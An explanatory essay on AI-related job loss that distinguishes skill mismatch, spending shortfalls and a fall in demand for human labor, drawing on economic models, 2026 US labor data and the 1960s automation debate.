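# AI job loss: telling workers' skill gaps from a shortage of demand for labor

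## Who loses work, and how many jobs there are

Job loss from artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when employers use software to do work they used to pay people to do. Some people who lose their jobs this way find new ones within weeks, while others search for months or give up. Economists have different explanations for the long searches. The available jobs may require skills these workers lack, or there may be too few jobs, in which case some people would be out of work however well trained everyone was. The difference matters for policy because retraining can teach workers the skills they lack but may not increase the number of jobs.

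Americans are having this argument while unemployment is low. Rainey (2026) reported a rate of 4.0 percent for November 2026 in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. But Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found in *Aggregate or Structural?* that unemployed people have been leaving unemployment more slowly since mid-2023.

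Which people are out of work and how many are out of work are separate questions, though easily confused. Researchers can answer the first from records of individuals, by checking who is young, who lacks a degree, or whose old job consisted of tasks that AI can now do. The number out of work depends on how many jobs employers offer and whether the people looking can fill them, so details about the jobless alone can't explain it.

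### Three diagnoses

In a *skill mismatch*, jobs are open, but the people out of work lack the skills for them or cannot move to them, for instance because the jobs are in another city.

A *spending shortfall* means total spending on goods and services is too low to employ everyone who wants work at current wages. Economists call this deficient aggregate demand.

A *fall in demand for human labor* means employers need fewer people, whatever their skills, at a given wage because machines do the work. This can happen even when total spending is high.

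That last possibility has no obvious place in the usual textbook categories of unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Creating jobs and economic security*, for example, divides unemployment into deficient-demand, structural (roughly, skill mismatch) and frictional (the ordinary time it takes to find a job).

Both a spending shortfall and a fall in demand for human labor leave too few jobs. The first reduces the output employers sell, and the second reduces the number of workers they need per unit of output. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of jobs. If employers sell 100 units and need one worker for each, there are 100 jobs. If customers then buy only 90 units, 90 jobs remain. If they still buy 100 units but AI lowers the need to 0.9 workers per unit, 90 jobs also remain.

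The two kinds of job loss need different remedies. After the cutback, lower interest rates or a tax cut can bring sales back to 100 units, restoring all 100 jobs. After the change in technology, sales are already at 100 units and would have to rise to about 111 to employ everyone. The economy may lack the electricity, buildings or machines to produce that much without pushing up prices. If AI can also do all of the additional work, the additional sales create no jobs.

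Needing fewer workers per unit does not prove that demand for human labor has fallen, because a cheaper product may sell in much larger quantities. *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) quotes a 1940 passage in which the economist Hans Staehle set out what one has to know: how far a device cuts the labor required, how far that cuts costs, how far lower costs cut prices, and how strongly buyers respond. Wages also matter. The economist Alvin Hansen argued in 1932 that sufficiently flexible wages would make unemployment from technology impossible. If that is right, a fall in demand for human labor lowers pay and need not change the number of people out of work.

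### One hundred people

In a hypothetical town, 100 people want work. In case A, employers offer 90 jobs, and all 100 people could do any of them. Employers prefer skilled people, so they hire the 90 most skilled, and the ten least skilled go without work.

In case B, employers offer 100 jobs, enough for everyone, and 90 people fill 90 of them. The ten jobs left over need a skill, say reading technical drawings, that the ten remaining people lack. (The other 90 have the skill and already use it where they work, so moving them around would not help.)

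In both cases, a researcher who collects records on all 100 people finds that everyone above a certain level of skill has a job and everyone below it has none, so skill predicts joblessness perfectly. Even in case A, any one of the ten would have had a job with more skill, but lack of skill does not explain why ten people are out of work.

Training ends unemployment in case B but not in case A. In case B, the ten unemployed workers learn to read drawings and take the ten open jobs. In case A, they can only move up the *hiring queue*, the order in which employers prefer applicants. If they pass the people just ahead of them, those people lose their jobs, and ten people are still out of work.

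An experiment could miss this. Suppose a training program picks five of the ten at random and later compares them with the other five. In both cases, all five trainees have jobs and none of the others do. But unemployment has dropped to five in case B and is still ten in case A, because five people outside the trial have lost their jobs to the trainees. Economists call such an effect on outsiders a spillover.

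| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs on offer | 90 | 100 |
| Out of work at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Vacant jobs at the start | 0 | 10 |
| Out of work after five people train | 10 | 5 |
| Out of work after all ten train | 10 | 0 |
| Out of work if employers instead add ten jobs that anyone can do | 0 | 0, with ten jobs still vacant |

The new jobs in the last row would employ the ten people in case B as well if anyone could do them, but the town would then have 110 jobs for 100 people. Employers would bid against each other for staff, and pay and prices would tend to rise. If the new jobs needed the missing skill, they would go unfilled, like the ten existing vacancies.

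Mitchell's *Training does not equal jobs!* tells an earlier version of Case A, in which 100 dogs are sent to dig for 95 bones. Trainers teach the dogs that found none to dig better, and after that different dogs go without. Mitchell was attacking an Australian plan under which everyone under 25 would be working, studying or training. In The New Republic's *How Dog Bones Explain the Economy*, researchers refine their theories about which of 100 dogs will get the best of 88 bones. Their findings are useful for helping a particular dog, but twelve dogs still get no bone. The blogger ckmurray (2019) likewise argued that where jobs are scarce, job training changes only the order of the queue.

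The story's main weakness is that it fixes the number of bones. Employers may open new jobs when applicants improve, and for decades Paul Samuelson's economics textbook warned students against the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that there is only so much useful work to do. Case A assumes there are always 90 jobs, which is a fair approximation for a few months in a deep slump but a poor one over ten years. Samuelson's own answer to high unemployment, as Küsters and Schneider quote it, was for governments to ensure that there were enough jobs overall. The same remedy fits case A if weak spending is to blame.

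Employers in case B could share the burden of closing the gap by redesigning the ten jobs or training workers on the drawings. *Rethinking the skills gap*, an overview by economists at the University of Warwick, gives three possible reasons why such a gap lasts. Workers may not learn the skills in demand, wages may give them too little incentive to learn, or firms may fail to create jobs that use the skills people already have.

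### Counting people and jobs

Case B has vacancies and case A has none. In a real economy, counting may not settle which case applies, because the counts depend on definitions, some of which have odd consequences.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and are available to start. People who have no job and haven't looked recently are outside the labor force, so the unemployment rate leaves them out. If the ten people in case A stopped looking, the town's unemployment rate would fall to zero without any new jobs. Similarly, the US unemployment rate fell in November 2026 even though the number of jobs shrank by 6,000, because, as Rainey reported, the labor force lost about 178,000 people that month.

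A *vacancy* is a job that an employer is trying to fill. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* requires that work be available, that the job be able to start within 30 days, and that the employer be recruiting from outside. A suitable candidate need not exist, so the ten unfilled jobs in case B would all count.

*Labor market tightness* is the number of vacancies per unemployed person. Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026), and 6.9 million people were unemployed in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026). That gives a ratio of about 1.1. The ratio in case B is 1, but the similarity proves little, because an economy in which people change jobs always has vacancies.

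Employers hired 5.4 million people in October, while 5.2 million quit, retired or lost their jobs. The *job-finding rate* is the share of unemployed people who find work in a given month, and the *separation rate* is the share of employed people who leave or lose their jobs. Unemployment can rise because more people lose their jobs or because unemployed people take longer to find work. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that layoffs and discharges in October ran at 1 percent of employment, near historic lows. On those numbers, workers in 2026 have more trouble getting a job than keeping one.

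*Slack* is unused labor that more spending could put to work without raising inflation. If weak spending explains the ten missing jobs in case A, the town's slack is ten workers. Case B has the same unemployment but no slack. The *natural rate of unemployment* is the rate that remains when spending is neither too low nor too high, and it includes unemployment from skill mismatch and normal job search. Leaving job search aside, the natural rate is 10 percent in case B and zero in case A.

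Economists can't observe the natural rate of unemployment directly and have to estimate it, so disagreements about the cause of unemployment lead to disagreements about how much slack there is. Based on the November figures, Carl Weinberg, the chief economist at High Frequency Economics, placed the United States at or very near full employment. "Few idle folks are available to put to work to make more GDP," he wrote. But hourly pay had risen by 3 percent over the year and prices by 3.7 percent, and falling real pay is hard to reconcile with employers competing for scarce workers.

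### When causes combine

A person can lose a job for one reason and stay out of work for another. An insurer may lay off a claims clerk because AI now reads the claims. If spending is weak, the clerk stays out of work because other offices that would normally have hired them are not hiring anyone. Hansen argued in the 1930s that booms provide the new jobs for people whom machines have displaced.

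A long shortage of jobs can also create a shortage of skill. A clerk who spends two years out of work forgets procedures, falls behind on new software and loses touch with former colleagues, and these problems remain when spending recovers.

The town can also have both problems at once. Suppose employers offer 95 jobs, but five require a skill that none of the jobless have. Ten people are out of work, as before. Training alone would fill the five vacancies but leave five people unemployed. Adding five ordinary jobs without training would also leave five unemployed, so employing everyone takes both measures.

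Borovičková and Macaluso found such a mixture in the United States. They sorted workers partly by AI exposure, a score for how far AI could do an occupation's tasks, which does not measure job loss. People left unemployment more slowly between July 2023 and March 2026, and workers in less exposed occupations accounted for roughly half of that slowdown. The slowdown was steepest among people in highly exposed occupations who are normally almost always employed, but they make up a small share of the unemployed and accounted for at most about a third of the total slowdown. Retraining programs for exposed occupations would therefore miss the larger part of the problem. The two economists use "aggregate part" for the change common to all groups, which could in principle include a general fall in demand for human labor as well as a spending shortfall.

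### "Technological unemployment" since 1928

Writers have used the term "technological unemployment" for nearly all of these situations. Keynes (1930) made it famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, where he defined it as unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, stresses that Keynes distinguished it from unemployment in slumps, the subject of his *General Theory* six years later. But Keynes discusses the two together in the essay's second paragraph, where he blames both the speed of technical progress and a banking system that kept interest rates too high.

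The term is slightly older than the essay. Küsters and Schneider trace it to the American economist Sumner Slichter, who in February 1928 attributed US unemployment to two main causes, "one cyclical and the other technological". Slichter believed that business cycles were coming under control and that technological unemployment would be permanent. The Great Depression began in 1929. In 1939 Joseph Schumpeter rejected the distinction, arguing that innovation drives the business cycle and that cyclical unemployment is therefore technological.

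Later economists seldom defined technological unemployment. Küsters and Schneider examined 133 articles that used the term in twelve leading economics journals, and 85 of them offered no definition. In 97 the authors treated technological unemployment as possible in theory, while only 36 stated or implied that it had happened. Three discussed it only as something permanent, and 95 gave no indication of how long it lasts. The existing definitions conflict. The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics* applies the term to particular types of workers whose skill has become redundant, even if total unemployment does not rise, whereas a much-cited 2002 article by Fabien Postel-Vinay is about the overall unemployment rate. Two economists could therefore agree that AI had put translators out of work while total employment had not fallen, but disagree about whether this was technological unemployment.

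Students have mostly learned the version that resembles case B. Küsters and Schneider searched 43 textbooks from 2004 to 2014 and found the term in none of them. About a third discussed workers displaced by technology, often under structural unemployment, and the few that mentioned a remedy recommended help with retraining. None mentioned that demand for labor could fall permanently.

Küsters and Schneider propose keeping the term but always stating the scale and duration of the unemployment. "Occupational technological unemployment" would then describe the translators' situation, which can occur in an economy with plenty of jobs. "Permanent aggregate technological unemployment" would mean a lasting fall in demand for human labor across the whole economy.

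## How models say AI could cost people their jobs

Economists have built formal models of how AI could cause a lasting fall in demand for human labor, and of how it could cut jobs by weakening spending. These models set out a chain of causes that follows from stated assumptions, but they cannot establish that either outcome is happening. Researchers can check whether the assumptions hold and look for the signs that should follow, such as more vacancies or falling pay.

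### Moving tasks from people to machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. At an insurer, the tasks might be reading a claim, checking it against the policy, calling the customer and approving payment. If AI can read claims for less than a clerk costs, the insurer gives that task to AI. This *displacement effect* lowers demand for labor. Claims handling also becomes cheaper, so customers or owners have more to spend, including on things that people make. This *productivity effect* raises demand for labor. New tasks may also appear, such as auditing the AI's decisions. If people do them better than machines can, a *reinstatement effect* raises demand for labor further.

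Workers' total pay equals the value of output times labor's share of it. Suppose output is worth $100 and workers get $60. AI then takes over a tenth of their work, which cuts labor's share from 60 to 54 percent. Total pay stays at $60 only if output rises by 11 percent. If output rises by 3 percent, total pay falls to about $56. New tasks that bring labor's share back up to 57 percent would raise total pay to about $59. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation always reduces labor's share but can raise or lower total demand for labor.

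The danger to workers is greatest when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the person. An automated phone menu that costs nearly as much as a receptionist removes the receptionist's job and saves almost nothing, so there is little new spending to create work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and consider them a bigger threat to labor demand than brilliant ones. In the simplest version of the model, where buyers spend equal amounts on every task and the stock of machines is fixed, one can work out the break-even point. If labor's share is 60 percent, automating one more task raises total pay only if a worker costs more than about five times as much as the machine. (The natural logarithm of the cost ratio has to exceed 1 divided by labor's share.)

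That threshold disappears if firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant price. Competition then makes firms pass the savings on to customers through lower prices, and the owners of machines earn no more per machine than before. Workers as a group gain, however small the savings. So wages depend on how fast companies can build data centers and power plants as well as on what AI can do.

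Acemoglu and Restrepo also used industry data to study why US employment had grown more slowly over the preceding three decades. They attributed the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. Their finding is a reason not to assume that new tasks will always appear fast enough to offset displacement, though the data predate generative AI.

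In this model, when demand for labor falls, wages fall until employers want to hire everyone, much as Hansen argued in 1932. People end up without jobs only if there is some further obstacle, and the models below differ mainly in which one they assume.

### Too few jobs even with perfect matching

One possible cause of unemployment is pay that does not fall. *Do Matching Frictions Explain Unemployment?* (Michaillat, 2012) starts from the standard "search-and-matching" model, in which people are out of work because job seekers and employers need time and money to find each other. The usual versions of that model would have no unemployment if the two sides could find each other instantly and for free, but in Michaillat's version some people would still have no job.

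He gets this result by assuming that wages adjust only partly when business is bad and that each additional worker adds less to output than the one before. For example, the daily wage in the previous section's town of 100 people might be $100. The 90th worker adds $100 a day to employers' revenue and the 91st would add $99, so employers stop at 90 even if recruiting costs nothing. This is case A, except that the number of jobs now depends on wages and sales. A lower wage or better sales would make the 91st worker worth hiring.

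Michaillat found that this rationing of jobs drives the rise in unemployment during recessions, while the difficulty of matching workers to jobs contributes little. Employers who are hiring have plenty of applicants and spend little to fill a job. Help with job search therefore achieves less in a slump than in a boom, and the case for unemployment insurance also changes.

Michaillat wrote about recessions, but the mechanism applies equally well to AI. Employers stop hiring at 90 people if the 91st would add too little, either because customers have stopped buying or because software already does the work that person would have done. Evidence that employers are rationing jobs therefore doesn't show which kind of shortage it is. Rationing is also a less persuasive explanation over decades than over a few bad years, because pay has more time to adjust.

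### AI that learns from the workers it replaces

In the model in Wang and Wong (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, AI can cause unemployment because workers who lose their jobs need time to find new ones. AI becomes more capable by learning from people who use it at work, and less capable as errors accumulate. Employers occasionally get a chance to replace a worker with AI, and these chances become more frequent as AI becomes more capable. The employer and worker then renegotiate pay, and the worker loses the job if no wage suits both.

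The economy can settle into one of three long-run states. If errors outpace learning, AI fades away and employment is the same as before AI. If AI improves up to a point and then stops, employers keep replacing people and employment is lower. If AI improves without limit, output per worker grows so fast that employers prefer to keep workers and use the threat of replacement to hold down workers' share of the proceeds. Employment is then slightly higher than before AI.

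Wang and Wong's much-quoted 23 percent loss of employment applies once AI has stopped improving. That happens when learning just offsets errors, which occurs when the share of people in work equals the error rate divided by the learning rate. Wang and Wong set the error rate at 0.462 a year and the learning rate at 0.632 a year, so employment falls from 95 percent to 73 percent. This loss of 22 points is 23 percent of the original jobs. About half the loss, 11.5 points, comes in the first five years. Output per worker eventually rises by 366 percent.

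The size of the loss depends on two inputs, an error rate and a learning rate, and neither comes from the labor market. For the error rate, Wang and Wong borrowed from Moore's law, the rule of thumb about how fast computer chips improve, and assumed that AI would lose half its capability in 18 months without new learning. They took the learning rate from the setting of the same name that controls how much each training step adjusts a neural network. They treated a common value, 0.001, as an hourly rate of improvement, then scaled it by working hours and by the share of workers using AI. They say the setting ranges from 0.0001 to 0.01. At the low end AI would never take off, and at the high end about 7 percent of people would be left in work. The mechanism is coherent, but the 23 percent figure is hard to take seriously as a forecast.

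In the calibrated model, unemployment is high because jobs end so often. On Wang and Wong's figures, the average job would last about six months, compared with nearly five years before AI. Yet firms post more vacancies because workers have become so productive, and unemployed people's monthly chance of finding a job rises from 28 percent to about 37 percent. The United States in late 2026 has the opposite pattern, with few layoffs and slow job-finding.

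This does not rule out the model for later years. Wang and Wong stress that, for some plausible parameter values, an economy heading for large job losses would at first look the same as one heading for none. They propose subsidizing jobs that AI might take, because people in those jobs also make AI better. Skill plays no part because all the workers in the model are identical.

### AI as a rival applicant

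Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a market that comes closer to the recent US pattern. In the simulation, 300 people compete with AI systems for openings at 25 firms. Each period, a person submits about one application and an AI system submits five. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and they dismiss a person if replacing them with AI would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs. Fofanah ran each version 30 times with and without AI.

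The main finding is that AI raises unemployment less when product demand is more elastic. *Elasticity* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment. At 2 it adds 4.1 points, at 4 it adds 0.7, and at 8 it adds 0.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A firm that can hire AI cheaply wants to produce more, but it must cut prices to sell the extra output. In the low-elasticity version, the 16th position at a firm brings in 63 percent as much revenue as the eighth, so the firm has little reason to grow. In the high-elasticity version the figure is 92 percent, and the firm keeps opening positions, many of which go to people. AI ends up with about a third of the work in every case.

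Cheaper AI also raises unemployment less in the simulation. Unemployment rises by 4.1 points when AI costs 70 percent of the human wage and by 9.2 points when it costs the full wage. At the full wage, firms dismiss nobody, but they have no cost savings to help them expand, and AI systems win most of the openings. This increase barely depends on how many applications each system sends. It is still 8.5 points with one application per period, because AI applicants don't face the search difficulties that people do.

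A labor market can thus lose many jobs to AI without a wave of layoffs. Fofanah also compared two ways of screening résumés and found that, as in the hiring queue, the choice changed who got hired but not how many people AI displaced. The simulation's numbers should not be applied to a real economy, because wages never change, the other parameters are stylized, and unemployment after AI arrives is around 32 percent. The elasticity is also always above 1, which excludes products whose sales barely rise when their prices fall.

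Job losses also have no effect on sales, because each firm's customers and their willingness to pay stay the same however many people lose their wages.

### When the people laid off are also customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how layoffs reduce consumer spending. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving in wages. The worker then spends less, but other firms lose most of those sales.

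In their illustrative example, scaled to a wage of $100, AI does a worker's task for $30, so the firm saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income through a new job or benefits and ends up $70 poorer. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If it has ten equal firms, the one that made the cut loses only $3.50 of those sales, far less than the $70 it saves, and its nine rivals lose the rest.

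Each firm weighs $70 against $3.50, whereas firms deciding together would weigh $70 against $35. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, so firms would stop automating at some point in either case, but the ten competing firms automate nearly twice as much as would maximize their joint profits. Understanding this does not change a firm's choice, because automating is better for it whatever the others do. An agreement to hold back would therefore fail unless someone could enforce it. The excess automation grows with the number of firms and disappears under a monopoly.

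Both profits and wages end up lower than if the firms had held back. When integration is easy and AI saves less than the industry loses in sales (in this example, when AI costs more than $65), firms that automate everything are worse off than if none had automated. As with so-so technologies, the danger is greater when the savings are small.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call for a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it imposes on rivals. In their model, retraining would shrink the problem without removing it. It would shrink the problem because they assume retraining raises the income displaced workers recover, which it would not do if employers had no further jobs to offer.

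In the model, firms always produce the same amount and sell all of it, so a fall in customers' spending lowers prices and profits but doesn't cause job losses. Jobs are lost only when machines directly replace workers. The model offers a reason firms might automate too much, but it doesn't cover whether weak sales would then cause more layoffs.

In Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, automation shifts income away from workers, who spend a large part of what they earn. Total spending can therefore fall, which may cause a slump. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, show how unemployment can arise in a similar setting if prices change slowly and employers rarely cut pay in dollar terms. In their model, AI reduces demand for labor in the short run even when it makes people more productive instead of replacing them. Because prices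 fall slowly, sales hardly grow at first, and firms need fewer people to make the same amount.

### Profits, prices and central banks

There are good replies to the argument that lost wages mean lost sales. The simplest is that when a dollar moves from wages to profits, owners may spend it on yachts or invest it in data centers, and either way someone else earns it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for this in an extension of their model and conclude that owners' spending narrows the gap but is unlikely to close it. With the numbers above, though, the gap would close if owners spent half of their profits within the industry, the same share the model assumes for workers. Rich people tend to spend a smaller share of their income, so the worry is reasonable. But the model also ignores what AI suppliers do with the $30 they receive for each task, and counting that would weaken the effect further.

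Falling prices could also prevent a shortage of demand. If AI makes goods cheaper, people can buy the same amount with less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their measure understates this gain to consumers. This helps less in the short run, when prices are slow to fall, and it does little for a household with no wage.

Central banks can also cut interest rates to make people and firms spend more. Fornaro and Wolf find that this can turn an AI slump into an AI boom, but interest rates cannot go far below zero, and persistently weak demand would bring them closer to that floor. Inflation is the more immediate problem, because prices have to rise if employers will keep everyone on only at lower real pay but do not cut pay in dollars. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies and cuts in labor taxes as well, which make people cheaper to employ without adding to inflation.

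Brault and colleagues add that a central bank cannot target one sector. Low rates meant to help laid-off claims clerks also stimulate construction and restaurants, which may already be short of staff. *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021) raises the possibility that cheap credit leads firms to buy more labor-saving machines, in which case lower rates could even reduce hiring. The central bank can respond effectively to a pure spending shortfall, but less effectively if firms are replacing people at the same time.

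AI was adding to US spending in 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would have looked without the boom in data centers. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 point of this was spent on imports, which create output and jobs abroad. Furman therefore estimates that the boom raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. The estimates rise to 0.6 percent and 0.3 points when they include the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose with the boom. In a labor force of about 170 million, 0.3 points is roughly half a million people.

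Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found the same contrast in the national accounts for the first three quarters of 2025, when AI investment greatly increased demand but contributed less to GDP growth.

The boom in data-center spending and share prices has so far had a larger effect on demand than any loss of spending by displaced workers, or at least one that economists can see more easily. Furman's estimate does not measure that loss, and it comes from a single model in which the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to offset part of the boom. If data-center spending returned to trend and the gains in share prices disappeared, the same model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the next, well short of a recession.

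Higher interest rates can also eliminate jobs that AI cannot do. Furman reports that spending on nonresidential construction, excluding data centers and power, fell 13 percent in a year after adjusting for costs. Some of that decline may be unrelated to AI. But a builder who lost work because the AI boom raised borrowing costs would not show up in any comparison based on AI exposure. Berger (2026) writes in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* that activity may be shifting from industries that need many workers to industries that need mostly equipment.

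### If AI could do nearly all work

In all the models so far, people still do some work better or more cheaply than machines. Suppose instead that AI and robots could do any job for $5 an hour. No employer would pay a person much more than that. An accountant who used to earn $40 an hour could retrain as an electrician but would still be offered about $5, so no skill would restore the old wage. Some people would work for $5, but others would decline, or a minimum wage would rule the job out.

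In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI automates the simpler ones first. In their model, if there is a limit to how complex human work can be, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever. Wages can also fall well before AI can do everything, if automation outpaces investment in machines and leaves too many people competing for the remaining tasks.

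In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo concludes that wages would settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Work that would take a lot of computing power would still pay well, as long as that power is scarce and has valuable uses. But labor's share of total income would shrink toward zero, because nearly all growth would come from adding computers.

One reason to doubt that AI will cost people their jobs is that some tasks may still need a person. If AI does 95 percent of a job and a person must do the rest, that person's time limits how much the firm can produce and may become more valuable. People may also prefer a human nurse or judge even when a machine performs as well. How much work these exceptions would support is an open question, and the new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model help workers only if AI learns them more slowly than people do.

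Berger, who expects painful disruption but not lasting mass unemployment, asks what all the new output would be for. People who forecast both very fast growth and mass unemployment seldom explain who would buy it. That's a fair question for anyone predicting a spending shortfall, but it has an answer in the limiting case. Owners could spend their entire income on more computers and on things that AI makes, which would employ almost nobody.

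Berger's argument is stronger on present conditions. He notes that software developers' share of US employment rose over the year to October 2026, although AI has changed their work more than most people's. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, likewise judge the effects on the labor market so far to be small and somewhat mixed. This evidence suggests that the limiting case has not yet arrived. It is a weaker guide to how far away that case is, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise for a long time before they fall.

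### Signs that separate the diagnoses

A spending shortfall and a fall in demand for human labor are hard to tell apart from data on workers alone, so it helps to look at firms' sales. Michaillat and Saez studied US unemployment with a model in which firms can have trouble finding customers, just as workers can have trouble finding jobs. They found that changes in employers' demand for labor explained most of the movement in unemployment, rather than mismatch between workers and jobs. Output was also high when sellers found buyers easily and low when they did not, which pointed to spending rather than technology as the cause. If AI were cutting jobs directly, firms could be selling plenty while employing fewer people.

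Inflation is a less reliable guide. *From Servers to Rates* (Melina and Villa, 2025) finds that investment in AI and other information technology raises inflation when the equipment complements workers, and warrants lower interest rates when it replaces them. Fornaro and Wolf find that replacing workers worsens the short-run trade-off between inflation and employment. A fall in demand for human labor could therefore come with either low or high inflation.

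Vacancies can also rise without a skill mismatch. In Wang and Wong's model, firms post more vacancies while AI displaces their workers, even though all the workers have the same skills. This makes it harder to interpret unfilled jobs, the classic sign of skill mismatch, which economists use to calculate a "mismatch index" of how poorly openings and job seekers line up.

The table lists what each diagnosis predicts if other conditions stay the same. The last column marks predictions that two diagnoses share, which cannot be used to distinguish them.

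| | Skill mismatch | Spending shortfall | Fall in demand for human labor | Shared predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Many, and hard to fill | Few, and quick to fill | Few if employers ration jobs; more if AI makes the remaining workers very productive, as in Wang and Wong | **Few:** spending shortfall and fall in labor demand. **Many:** mismatch and fall in labor demand |
| Wages | Rise for the missing skills, lag for others | Grow slowly in most jobs | Lag or fall where AI competes, and eventually elsewhere; may rise for people whose work AI complements | **Broad weakness:** spending shortfall and fall in labor demand. **Gains for some skills only:** mismatch and fall in labor demand |
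| Inflation | Rises if policy adds spending before people have the skills | Tends to fall | Low or high, depending on how prices and wages adjust | **Low:** spending shortfall and fall in labor demand. **High:** mismatch and fall in labor demand |
| Workers less exposed to AI | Do well if they have the skills in demand | Lose work too | Little affected at first; later compete with displaced workers for jobs | **Little harm:** mismatch and an early fall in labor demand. **Wide harm:** spending shortfall and a later fall |
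| Firms' sales | Limited by lack of suitable staff | Weak, with idle capacity | Can be strong while employment falls | None |
| Gain from retraining | Fills vacant jobs and lowers total unemployment | Moves trainees up the hiring queue; total hardly changes until spending recovers | Moves trainees up the queue while some human work still pays; in the limiting case restores nobody's old wage | **Trainees gain, total hardly changes:** spending shortfall and fall in labor demand |

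## Two earlier disputes: the 1960s and the years after 2008

Economists have had this argument in the United States twice before while unemployment was high, in the early 1960s and after 2008. Both times, one side expected that if spending increased, employers would quickly run out of suitable workers, and prices would rise while many people stayed out of work. The other side expected the extra spending to create jobs even for people with little schooling. Unemployment later fell well below the level at which economists who blamed a skill mismatch had expected it to stop. But the 1960s are a weaker test than they first appear, because of a war, a military draft and changes in the statistics.

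### Automation and a tax cut

At the end of the Korean War in 1953, about 3 percent of the US labor force was unemployed. The rate then rose in each recession without falling all the way back afterward, and by 1963 it was 5.6 percent. Factories were installing automatic machinery during those years, and many people linked it to the rise in unemployment.

Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, argued that automation and other changes had "twisted" the demand for labor. As Killingsworth (1979) recalled in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, farm work was disappearing while education, health care and research were growing. That meant fewer jobs for people with little schooling and more for people with a lot, and workers were adapting too slowly to the change.

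Killingsworth's main evidence was that between 1950 and 1962 the unemployment rate rose among men with twelve years of school or less and fell among male college graduates. He concluded that an expansion would soon use up the available graduates, and that unemployment could not fall far below 5 percent. William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, took a similar view. Time's *The Economy* reported his warning that trying to cure such unemployment with massive stimulus would cause inflation.

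Walter Heller, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, blamed weak spending for high unemployment in his October 1963 testimony to the Senate, *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower* (Heller, 1963). The Council argued that in each recovery, tax revenue grew faster than government spending, which held back demand before the economy reached full employment. A tax cut of about $11 billion would leave households and firms with more to spend. The people who earned that money would spend most of it in turn, so total spending would eventually rise by about $30 billion. The Council forecast that this would lower unemployment to 4 percent and help most where unemployment was highest.

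Heller's Council supported retraining but expected little from it while jobs were scarce. It expected employers to train people or reorganize the work if particular skills ran short. Killingsworth thought the Council overestimated how well the labor market would adjust. In hearings on the *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965), he told the U.S. Congress that employers had reorganized work in the Second World War only because shipyards and aircraft plants were producing many times as much as before, which made it worthwhile to split skilled jobs into simple ones. He said a 10 percent rise in output would not be enough to justify doing so.

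### Had unemployment become more concentrated?

Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered Killingsworth in lectures in Stockholm, which Congress reprinted with the hearings. He accepted that unemployment was far higher among unskilled laborers (12.4 percent in 1962) than among professional and technical workers (about 1.5 percent). But he argued that laborers had always had higher unemployment and that slumps always hurt them more, because employers tend to keep skilled staff who would be expensive to replace when sales recover. A growing skill mismatch would therefore have to show up as more unemployment among laborers than weak spending normally caused.

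Edward Kalachek found that when overall unemployment rose by 1 percentage point, it typically rose by about 2.6 points among unskilled laborers and by a quarter of a point among professional and technical workers. He and the Council used the pattern from 1948 to 1957 to predict how much each group's unemployment would rise by 1962. Unemployment rose 0.4 points more than predicted among laborers and 0.4 points less than predicted among semiskilled workers. In manufacturing, where automation was spreading, it rose half a point less than predicted.

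Edward Denison's comparison of the 1950 and 1960 censuses supported the same conclusion. After he adjusted for a change in definitions, national unemployment was almost identical in the two years. The gaps between states' unemployment rates had narrowed, whereas they should have widened if some regions had been left behind.

Solow also added a middle year to Killingsworth's figures on schooling:

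| | Overall unemployment rate | Rate for male college graduates |
|---|---|---|
| April 1950 | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| March 1957 | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| March 1962 | 6.0% | 1.4% |

Graduates' unemployment had more than doubled since 1957, while the overall rate had risen by about half. So the shift in favor of graduates came before 1957, and it had not stopped unemployment from falling to about 4 percent.

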